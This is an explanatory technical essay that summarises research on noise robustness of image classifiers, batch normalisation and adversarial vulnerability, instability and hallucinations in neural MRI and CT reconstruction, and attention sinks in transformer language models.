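Blurring averages neighbouring values, which also reduces random noise, so the same design choices might make a classifier more robust to grainy images. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested this idea on 1,174 pretrained image classifiers from timm, a public library. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet before and after adding Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel value, with a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the maximum pixel value. They added noise only for testing.

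They ranked the models by accuracy before and after adding noise and treated a rise in rank as a sign of robustness. They then compared models that differed in a single design choice. Four choices went with larger rises in rank or higher accuracy under noise:

- a larger kernel in the first layer
- a lower input resolution, such as 224 × 224 pixels instead of 384 × 384
- average pooling instead of max pooling
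- vision transformers trained on labelled images instead of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, so its first kernel is the size of a patch. In the study's comparison of these transformers, a model with 32-pixel patches rose the most, by 506 places.

The ranking, however, favours models that start with low accuracy. The top model cannot rise and the bottom one cannot fall. Kim and colleagues respond that they compare pairs of models instead of interpreting any single change in rank, but the bias remains when the two models in a pair start at different accuracies. It is plain in three versions of one vision transformer that differ only in patch size:

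| Patch size | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.30 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.34 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.40 | 327 |

The version with the largest patches gains the most places, but it loses the most accuracy and remains the least accurate under noise. The study's main table of vision transformers contains nine pairs that differ by one step in patch size, from 8 to 16 pixels or from 16 to 32. In all nine, the model with larger patches gained more places but was less accurate under noise. It lost fewer percentage points of accuracy in only four. Someone who chose a model by the number of places gained would often get a worse classifier for noisy images.

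The result for resolution is stronger. The same table has twelve pairs of models that differ only in resolution, and in every pair, noise reduced the lower-resolution model's accuracy by fewer points. In nine pairs, that model was also more accurate under noise, despite being less accurate without it. In the most extreme case, a very small model was 40.3% accurate under noise at 224 pixels but only 30.5% at 384.

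Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on five smaller datasets (pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars), varying the size of the first kernel and the resolution. Larger kernels and lower resolutions both improved accuracy under noise. These experiments are stronger evidence for larger kernels than the rankings are, because they compared accuracy under noise directly.

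Their explanation starts with a kernel that averages a square of $k \times k$ pixels. Each of its $k^2$ weights is $1/k^2$, so independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ comes out with variance

$$k^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{k^4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

Doubling the kernel's width therefore leaves a quarter of the noise variance. By a similar argument, shrinking a noisy image from 384 to 224 pixels, with a suitable blur, leaves about a third. The theorem assumes that the kernel acts as a blur. Kim and colleagues checked this for box-shaped and bell-shaped kernels, but a trained kernel may instead detect edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels. A larger kernel also discards detail, which may be why transformers with large patches start at lower accuracy.

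### Average pooling and max pooling

If the four values in a pooling window are equal and each receives independent noise with variance 1, their average is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 0.25. The maximum is the value that the noise has raised most, so it is 1.03 too high on average, with a mean squared error of 1.55. The disadvantage is smaller when one value is far above the others, because the maximum is then nearly always that value and its mean squared error approaches 1, the variance of the noise in a single value.

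To test the effect in whole networks, Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with either average pooling or nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps the value at a fixed position. The table shows accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Nearest neighbour | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
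| Everyday objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling had the highest mean on all five datasets, though its lead on the bird dataset was smaller than the variation between runs. It also beat max pooling on every dataset in two other ResNets, one twice as deep. In those networks it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, by at most 1.6 points.

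How later layers downsample also matters. Two ResNet variants, C and D, have the same first layers, but C skips positions when it downsamples, while D averages first. Under noise, D was more accurate on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 12.7 points. These comparisons are better evidence than the rankings because they hold the data and training procedure fixed and measure accuracy itself.

### Input scaling in CLIP models

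Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The study's vision transformers trained on labelled images divide by 0.5, while CLIP models divide by about 0.26 to 0.28, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. If the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, the whole system's constant is at most $L/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three divisors. For the same $L$, this bound is 0.5/0.261, or about 1.91, times as large with CLIP's scaling.

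Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP models on the pet photographs with different scaling constants. Replacing CLIP's own constants with a divisor of 0.5 raised accuracy under noise by 6.5 to 21.6 points. Divisors of about 0.225 gave lower accuracy than CLIP's own constants in all six models. The ranking of the three sets of constants matches the theory. The larger divisor also produced gains on the four other datasets.

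Scaling does not explain the whole difference, so the learned weights must matter too. Two models trained on labelled images gained only 0.7 and 1.0 points from the same switch, although the bound changes by the same factor for them. Even with CLIP's constants, they reached 88.2% and 91.9% under noise, while the best CLIP model reached 87.2% with the better constants. Training could produce a first layer with weights small enough to cancel the effect of the scaling entirely.

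The rankings also make CLIP models look more fragile than they are. In the ImageNet comparison, all four CLIP models fell in rank and all four models trained on labels rose. Yet under noise, every CLIP model was still more accurate than two of the models trained on labels. A model trained on labels also lost the most accuracy, 20.9 points.

### What batch normalisation computes

During training, batch normalisation processes each unit of a layer in the same way. It takes the unit's values $h_1, \dots, h_B$ for the $B$ inputs in the batch and computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It then replaces each value with

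$$\tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance also run over all positions in the image.

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $c$ is negligible. In a batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the 4 becomes −0.45. In a batch of 0, 1, 3 and 4, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the 4 becomes 1.26.

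This dependence on the rest of the batch would be unacceptable in a finished product, so the network also keeps running averages of the means and variances during training. A typical rule adds a tenth of the newest batch's value to nine tenths of the old average. After training, the network uses these averages, now fixed, in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which removes the dependence. The dependence returns if a developer forgets to switch the network out of training mode.

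Once its averages are frozen, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies each unit's value by one constant and adds another. The multiplier is large for a unit whose values varied little in training. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, the layer magnifies every change tenfold. Software can merge these constants into the weights of the preceding layer, so a network without normalisation could compute the same outputs with different weights. If batch normalisation makes classifiers fragile, it does so by changing which weights training finds.

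### Robustness with and without batch normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained matching networks with and without these layers. They mainly used VGG networks, which were designed before networks relied on batch normalisation. For ImageNet, they used existing pretrained models. They tested the networks on clean images, on images with Gaussian noise, and on images with adversarial perturbations found by repeated gradient steps. The table gives accuracy without batch normalisation, then with it. Attack strengths differ between datasets, so the numbers are comparable only within each row.

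| Dataset and network | Clean images | Noise | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0% → 97.9% | 93.0% → 76.6% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG with 8 layers | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 8 layers | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG with 16 layers (top five labels) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

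The WideResNet labelled unnormalised still contains one batch normalisation layer. The VGG network lost 15 points under attack on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10.

The paper's abstract reports double-digit losses of robustness on five datasets, but not every test showed losses that large. Under attack, losses across the four ImageNet pairs were 8.5 to 11.0 points when any of the top five labels counted as correct, but only 2.4 to 4.2 points when just the top label did. The top-label losses may be smaller partly because there was little accuracy left to lose. Under noise, three of the four normalised ImageNet models were more accurate than their counterparts. The evidence for adversarial vulnerability is therefore more consistent than the evidence for vulnerability to noise.

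Galloway and colleagues also tested 19 common kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10. All the normalised networks did worse on every type of noise, and one VGG network lost 20.9 points under Gaussian noise. But normalisation raised the average error rate across all 19 corruptions by only 1.6 to 2.0 points, and it helped the WideResNet with changed contrast, snow and spatter. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on fine texture, which noise destroys and those other corruptions largely preserve.

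### Competing explanations and alternatives

Galloway and colleagues' main explanation is that batch normalisation discards information. It removes differences in mean and variance between batches, even when those differences help to distinguish the classes. Stacking many such layers also magnifies small differences between batches. In a randomly initialised network without activation functions, the researchers showed that two clearly separated classes became mixed by the 14th layer. They also cite a proof that gradients in very deep normalised networks grow exponentially with depth. But the MNIST network in the table lost 43.8 points with only one batch normalisation layer, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

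The gap remained when Galloway and colleagues tested whether a difference in training could also be responsible. They trained for longer and used an initial step size ten times larger for the normalised networks. Batch normalisation permits larger training steps, which some researchers consider one of its main benefits. For a 13-layer VGG network, accuracy under attack was 40.3% without normalisation and 28.5% with it.

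Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, makes a bigger difference. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, accuracy under attack was as follows:

| | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| With batch normalisation | 8.6% | 66.2% |

A normalised network with weight decay was more robust than an unnormalised one without weight decay. Developers who follow the inventors' suggestion to reduce weight decay when using batch normalisation may cause much of the loss of robustness themselves. But weight decay did not eliminate the difference in robustness between normalised and unnormalised networks, and it lowered the normalised network's accuracy on clean images from 98.2% to 96.2%.

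A gradient-based attack can fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, which makes the network look more robust than it is. To check for this, Galloway and colleagues made perturbations on one ImageNet model and tried them on another. Unnormalised models attacked with images made on normalised models kept 10.5 to 16.4 percentage points more accuracy than normalised models did in the reverse case. This agrees with the results of the direct attacks and makes it unlikely that uninformative gradients produced them.

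Deep networks are harder to train without batch normalisation. One of ten attempts to train the 13-layer VGG network without it failed, and 13 layers was the greatest depth that worked with standard initial weights. Fixup, a method that chooses the initial weights of residual networks more carefully, allowed the 28-layer WideResNet to be trained with a single normalisation layer, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Vision transformers and some recent convolutional networks use layer normalisation instead. Galloway and colleagues did not test those designs, so their experiments do not show how much of the vulnerability would remain if layer normalisation replaced batch normalisation.

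## Neural networks that reconstruct medical images

An MRI scanner records measurements, and software turns them into the image a doctor examines. Neural networks now do this more accurately than traditional methods. But *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows that these networks can also add realistic details that are absent from the patient's body, or remove real ones. Part of the problem is that fast scans take so few measurements, which no choice of architecture can fix.

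### What a shortened scan leaves out

Reconstruction means finding $x$ in the equation

$$y = Ax + e$$

where $x$ is the image written as a list of $N$ numbers, $y$ is the list of $m$ measurements and $e$ is noise. The matrix $A$ describes the scanner. In MRI it splits the image into wave patterns (the Fourier transform) and keeps the strengths of some of them. In computed tomography (CT), it adds up how much the body absorbs along each X-ray's path.

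Measuring fewer wave patterns shortens an MRI scan but leaves more unknowns than equations. For example, a 256 × 256 pixel image has 65,536 unknowns, but a scan that measures a quarter of the patterns gives only 16,384 equations.

The null space of $A$, also called its kernel, contains every image $n$ for which $An = 0$. Adding such an image to $x$ leaves the measurements unchanged, because $A(x+n) = Ax$. For example, if a scanner recorded only the sum of two pixels, it could not distinguish (3, 1) from (2, 2), and their difference, (1, −1), would be in the null space. In the MRI example, the null space has 49,152 dimensions. Other details lie close to the null space and change the measurements so little that noise can hide the change.

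Software therefore needs assumptions about what images look like. Sparse regularisation, the main classical approach, assumes that a few numbers can describe the image well. One version, total variation, assumes that the image consists mostly of flat regions with few edges. Among the images that fit the measurements, it picks the one with the smallest sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. A network instead learns its assumptions from measurements paired with correct images.

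### Accuracy against stability

Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ by 1, while their measurements differ by only 0.01. If a reconstruction function $\Psi$ recovers both correctly, its Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$L \ge \frac{\|\Psi(Ax') - \Psi(Ax)\|}{\|Ax' - Ax\|} = \frac{1}{0.01} = 100$$

If the noise equals $A(x'-x)$, which has size 0.01, it turns the measurements of $x$ into those of $x'$. The function then outputs $x'$, an error of size 1.

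Gottschling and colleagues prove a version that allows for imperfect reconstructions. If a function reconstructs $x$ and $x'$ with errors below $\eta$, and their measurements differ by at most $\eta$, it must magnify some small changes in the measurements by at least $(\|x-x'\| - 2\eta)/\eta$. For images 1 apart, this bound is 98 when $\eta$ is 0.01 and 998 when $\eta$ is 0.001. The theorem applies to every continuous function, so it covers classical methods as well as networks. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse a related trade-off for problems that have enough equations but strongly amplify noise.

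Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method, illustrates the trade-off between stability and bias. It minimises $\tfrac12\|y - Ax\|^2 + \lambda\|x\|^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours images with smaller values. If the scanner shrinks some detail to a fraction $s$ of its size, the method multiplies the measurement of that detail by $s/(s^2+2\lambda)$. With $s = 0.01$ and no regularisation, the factor is 100. With $\lambda = 0.005$ it is only 0.99, but the reconstructed detail then has about 1% of its true strength. *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms* (Del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser, 2022) derives the general stability bound and also notes that more regularisation gives more stability and more bias.

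Training usually pushes a network towards accuracy by reducing its error on the training images. If two of those images have nearly the same measurements, a network with a low enough training error must be unstable.

### Invented and missing details

A stable network can still invent details. Let $d$ be a detail, such as a small lesion, whose measurements have size at most $\delta$. Suppose that a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ reconstructs the image $x + d$ to within $\delta$. Now scan a patient whose true image is $x$, without the lesion, with noise of size at most $\delta$. The measurements differ from those of $x + d$ by at most $2\delta$, so the output can move by at most $2L\delta$, and

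$$\|\Psi(Ax+e) - (x+d)\| \le (1+2L)\,\delta$$

With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the output is within 0.05 of the image with the lesion. The same argument works in reverse, so a network that reconstructs the healthy image accurately can erase a real lesion. Researchers call false but realistic features hallucinations.

Gottschling and colleagues added two artificial details to a brain image. One was a Mickey Mouse figure in the null space, meaning that it did not change the measurements, and the other was a thumb that changed them substantially. They trained a network to reconstruct the combined image from 20% of the usual measurements. When they then removed both details and simulated a new scan, the network's reconstruction still included the Mickey Mouse figure but not the thumb.

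Good test results can't rule out such errors. Another of their theorems applies to any finite set of images that a network reconstructs well, which may include all its training and test images. If the scan picks up some detail weakly enough, this set belongs to infinitely many larger collections in which the network adds a false detail to every other image. A procedure with information about the larger collection could avoid these errors by choosing a suitable network for each scan. The theorem doesn't show that real brain scans form such a collection.

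Random noise can also cause these errors, even when no one has deliberately chosen a perturbation. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the probability of this is nonzero whenever the conditions for instability hold, although it may be tiny. For some noise distributions with a small nonzero average, the probability can be as close to one as desired, but scanner noise normally averages zero. In one of their experiments, noise that averaged zero made a network called Deep MRI omit a feature of the image.

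Evidence from clinical scans is harder to interpret. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, which reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained artefacts absent from the standard scans. In two patients, false spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans confirmed there were no lesions. The comparison changed both the scan and the software, so it doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

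### Tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six published networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They looked for three kinds of instability:

- Tiny perturbations: they searched for barely visible changes to the image, or small changes to its measurements, that altered the reconstruction as much as possible.
- Small structural changes: they added playing-card symbols and letters to the image and checked whether these survived.
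- More measurements: they gave a network more measurements than it was trained on and checked whether the image improved.

The table shows the results, with a dash where the article's main text reports none.

| Network | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols or letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Severe distortion | Preserved | Design does not allow them |
| Deep MRI (MRI) | Severe distortion | Preserved | Better images |
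| MRI-VN (MRI) | Misleading artefacts | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderately unstable | — | Worse images |
| Ell 50 (CT) | — | All lost | Much worse images |
| DAGAN (MRI) | — | Heavily blurred | Worse images |

The Deep MRI network preserved symbols it had never encountered in training, even with fewer measurements than it was trained on, but almost invisible perturbations made it produce false structures that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. These structures persisted when the researchers added random noise a quarter as large as the perturbation. With the AUTOMAP network, increasingly strong perturbations made a small heart symbol fade and then disappear, while the rest of the image looked like an ordinary noisy scan.

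The third instability could arise in routine use, because some MRI machines let the operator choose the number of measurements for each scan. Antun and colleagues conclude that developers must retrain a network for every sampling pattern. Training affects how severe this instability is. Ell 50, trained only on images of ellipses, deteriorated faster than Med 50, which has the same architecture but was trained on medical images. Work reviewed by Gottschling and colleagues suggests that training on several sampling patterns can reduce the instability.

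The researchers also ran sparse regularisation on the perturbed data. It produced good images, so they concluded that the networks were at fault, not the reconstruction problem. But they had searched only for perturbations that harmed the networks, not for any that harmed sparse regularisation.

### Attacking a classical method too

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared neural networks with total variation more fairly in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. For each method and noise limit, they searched for the perturbation of the measurements that caused the largest reconstruction error. They tested more than 25 networks this way, on tasks ranging from artificial signals to MRI scans of knees.

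In every setting, some ordinary networks were at least as robust as total variation. Both methods were much more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. For the knee scans, the networks had smaller errors than total variation even without noise. Under strong attack, total variation blurred fine detail, while the networks kept images sharp but produced tiny false vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. Similar average errors can therefore have different medical consequences, because visible blur alerts a doctor to be careful and a sharp false vessel gives no such warning.

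Some false structures came from the altered measurements rather than the network. In a test with images of ellipses, Genzel and colleagues found a perturbation that made a network produce false ellipses. Total variation produced the same false ellipses from the same perturbed measurements. Perturbations chosen against total variation did not transfer to the networks.

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) also found that deliberately chosen perturbations harm both trained networks and untrained ones, which fit their weights to a single scan without training images. Both kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy on data that differed from the data used to tune them.

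These studies weaken the claim that networks are uniquely unstable, but they do not remove the instability. Sparse regularisation, a classical method, is guaranteed to recover images stably if the images are sparse and no two sparse images have nearly the same measurements. Gottschling and colleagues note that these conditions also prevent the transfer of details described above. Real scans may not meet these conditions, and different implementations of sparse regularisation have behaved differently under attack. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) reports a toy problem in which total variation preserved every jump in a signal under attack, although the overall error grew noticeably.

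The choice of measurements affects both kinds of method. When Genzel and colleagues measured along parallel lines instead of lines radiating from the centre, a network and total variation both became more sensitive, even though the parallel pattern collected 23% of the full scan instead of 17%. The parallel pattern left some vertical features closer to the null space.

Software that uses a reconstructed image can still make errors when the reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and searched for perturbations that changed the classifier's output. They succeeded with every method, including total variation, while the reconstructed digits remained recognisable. Someone able to alter the measurements could target an automated diagnosis this way, though Genzel and colleagues point out that medical imaging rarely involves an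 attacker.

### Training with noise

Developers often create training data by taking a complete scan, computing an image from it and deleting some of the measurements. The remaining measurements then match the image exactly, as if the scanner had no noise. Genzel and colleagues found that a network trained on exact data can learn an accurate but unstable rule. For one network that reconstructed handwritten digits, the error rose sharply when the adversarial perturbation reached about 15% of the size of the measurements. The error did not rise this way when the same network was trained with random noise added to its measurements.

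Training with noise makes a network less sensitive to tiny perturbations, because it must give nearly the same output for many slightly different measurements, but it also makes the network less accurate. Gottschling and colleagues trained one architecture with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The version trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, and the version trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

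How much protection training with noise gives varies. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier tests were unstable partly because their training did not account for noise. But Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP failed badly even though its training data contained noise.

Training with noise does not prevent hallucinations. A detail in the null space is absent from the measurements with or without noise, so including or omitting it is still a guess. Iagaru and colleagues prove that an overly stable method will transfer false details, because it gives nearly the same image for patients whose true images differ. A design with a bounded Lipschitz constant has the same limitation.

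### Agreement with the measurements

Another remedy makes the network check its image against the scan. After each stage of processing, an iterative network can compute

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda A^{*}(Ax - y)$$

where $A^{*}$ turns a mismatch in the measurements into a correction to the image, and the learned number $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In Genzel and colleagues' experiments, such a network was generally more accurate and more robust than networks that only cleaned up a first rough reconstruction.

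Iagaru and colleagues call a method consistent if simulating a scan of its output always reproduces the measurements to within the noise limit $\epsilon$. Suppose a consistent method adds a false detail $d$ to an image $x$, and let $A$ denote the simulated scan. The measurements $y$ are within $\epsilon$ of both $Ax$ and $A(x+d)$, so $\|Ad\| \le 2\epsilon$. Consistency therefore rules out false details that would change the measurements by more than twice the noise limit, but not details in the null space of $A$, for which $Ad = 0$. It also doesn't guarantee stability, because when two different images both fit the measurements, a little noise can switch the output from one to the other.

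The remaining uncertainty depends on the feasible set, which contains all the realistic images that could have produced the measurements within the noise limit. Its diameter $D$ is the largest distance between any two of its members. For any image a method outputs, some member must be at least $D/2$ away, since otherwise all members would be less than $D$ apart. If the output is realistic and consistent with the measurements, it belongs to the feasible set, so its error can't exceed $D$. A better network can't change $D$, but a different or longer scan can, as can reliable information that narrows the range of possible images.

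Iagaru and colleagues estimate $D$ from a library of reference images. Their algorithm simulates a scan of each image, keeps the images whose measurements match the patient's to within the noise limit, and finds the largest distance between any two of them. They prove that the estimate approaches $D$ as the library grows, if the images are drawn suitably from the full range of realistic images. A finite library can underestimate $D$ but not overestimate it, so a large estimate is a reliable sign that the scan leaves important details undetermined, but a small one doesn't rule this out.

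A small lesion contributes little to the distance between two whole images, so the researchers also measure distances within selected regions. Their theorem about unavoidable hallucinations applies to methods that output one image or several similar ones. It does not apply to a generative model that shows several clearly different images that all fit the scan, but the spread of those images reliably measures uncertainty only if the model has learned the true range of possibilities.

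### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Training may be unable to find a stable and accurate network even when one exists. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for some problems no algorithm can produce such a network. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the work, no amount of training data or computing power removes this barrier.

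A small version of sparse regularisation shows how this can happen. The task is to find the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ that minimise

$$|x_1| + |x_2| \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = y$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both close to 1. If $a_1$ is larger, the answer is $(y/a_1, 0)$. If $a_2$ is larger, it is $(0, y/a_2)$. Either formula is a network with one layer and a Lipschitz constant of about 1, so a stable and accurate network exists for every pair of coefficients.

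A program that chooses between the formulas can read only finitely many digits of $a_1$ and $a_2$ before it stops. Suppose that every digit it reads is consistent with both being exactly 1. For $y = 1$, the two possible answers are about (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, so the chosen network's output must be at least about 0.7 from one of them. Changing an unread digit can make that one the correct answer. The program still chooses the same network, whose output is then wrong by at least about 0.7. This can happen however many digits the program reads.

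The barrier is in obtaining a network from data, so proving that a good network exists doesn't give developers a way to obtain it. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) similarly proves that, for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable ones exist.

The barrier does not apply to every reconstruction problem. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes FIRENET, a network that an algorithm can compute and that is provably accurate and stable under certain conditions. One condition is sparsity in levels, which means roughly that the image has few important components at each scale, from broad shapes to fine detail. FIRENET's guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the images, as the guarantees for classical methods do.

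## Why transformers give so much attention to the first token

Softmax makes a transformer's attention weights sum to one, even when no token holds anything useful. Trained language models usually put the spare weight on the first token, almost regardless of what that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

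### How a head outputs almost nothing

An attention layer consists of several heads that apply the attention formula in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The layer combines their outputs and adds the result to each token's list of numbers, so a head leaves a token unchanged only if the head's output for that token is zero.

Suppose a token can attend to ten tokens and none of them is relevant to it. If all ten scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant values. If the first token's score is instead 10 higher than the others, its weight is 0.9996 and the head outputs almost exactly that token's value. When that value is near zero, the head adds almost nothing.

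Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, calculate how small the value must be. Let the sink receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, let no token's value be longer than $V$, and let the output be no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

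With 95% of the attention on the sink, $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.063.

Some heads in real models work on some inputs and do nothing on others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. A head in Llama 2 7B attends to many tokens in computer code but only to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

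In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is therefore the only one that every token can attend to, which makes it a convenient attention sink. Sinks also form on other tokens that carry little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists punctuation in language models and plain background patches in vision transformers.

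### Massive activations

Sink tokens often have massive activations, a few internal values that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of seven language models as the first token. In each model, at least 98.4% of the entries developed massive activations in that position.

In Llama 2 7B, these large values appear in the second of 32 layers, in the small network that processes each token separately. Later layers only add to a token's numbers, and their additions are usually a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the large values persist. The 31st layer then adds values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

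The small network can produce such large values because it multiplies two functions of its input. If one input entry becomes ten times larger, the output can become a hundred times larger. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in Llama 3.2 1B to a single entry out of 2,048. In one example, that entry was 8.8 for the first token, while the token's other entries were all below 2 in absolute value. Random inputs also triggered massive activations when their largest value was in this position, but not when it was in either of two other positions. The researchers found such an entry in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion weights. They dispute Sun and colleagues' assumption that the network's activation function barely changes these tokens' values, which was approximately true in only one of the six models.

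Normalisation turns massive activations into a stable target for attention. Language models usually normalise a token's activations by dividing them by their root mean square. This turns (2000, −1000, 3, 1) and (1000, −500, −2, 4) into almost the same list, about (1.79, −0.89, 0, 0), because the large entries have the same ratio in both. Tokens with such massive activations therefore have nearly the same key in every text, and training can adjust a head's queries to match it.

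However, sinks don't depend on massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the sink ratio, which is the share of heads with a strong sink, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
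|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| A tanh-like function instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head's output | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |

Both changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations and left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions late in a text removed most of the sinks but not the massive activations. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when the training data includes short contexts. Models with smaller heads also had fewer sinks, but they predicted text less well.

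### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention cannot solve one simple task without a sink. Each input begins with a fixed start token, and exactly one later token is a trigger. Three entries of each token mark it as start, trigger or ordinary. The other entries are random, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

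The first theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ with the following property. If the layer's worst error is at most $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

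1. The first position can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the start token's value is near zero.
2. Suppose an ordinary token keeps a fixed share of the attention at a position that must output zero, however small the error becomes. Its value must then be near zero too. Several large values can't cancel each other out, because the layer must also output zero on shorter inputs that contain fewer of these tokens.
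3. This happens with more than a negligible probability, so the layer erases a whole set of ordinary tokens. The set includes two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in just one content entry.
4. Now put a trigger directly after each of them, in inputs of three tokens. The correct outputs differ by $\frac{1}{2}(z - z')$. But the layer has erased both values, so its outputs can differ noticeably only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain. For a suitable choice of entry, this cannot produce the required difference.

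ReLU attention solves the task without a sink. At position $i$, it replaces the softmax weights with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{score})/(i-1)$, so all the weights can be zero. In Ran-Milo's solution, only a trigger produces positive scores, and it gives the same positive score to every token except the start token. If the trigger is the fourth token and these scores are 1, tokens two to four each get a weight of 1/3, and the output is their average. At non-trigger positions, all scores are zero, so the output is zero.

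Trained networks behaved as the theorems predict. On inputs of 16 tokens, a softmax layer put nearly all its attention on the start token wherever it had to output zero. A ReLU layer put almost none there and was about as accurate.

The proof also covers other kinds of attention whose weights always sum to at least a fixed positive amount, as long as adding a token never raises an existing weight. Ran-Milo therefore expects that penalising attention to the first token would either damage such a computation or move the sink elsewhere.

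The theorem is weaker for networks with several layers, guaranteeing only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained four-layer network, one head had no sink. The theorem also covers only attention layers. A real transformer has small feed-forward networks between them, which might cancel an unwanted output.

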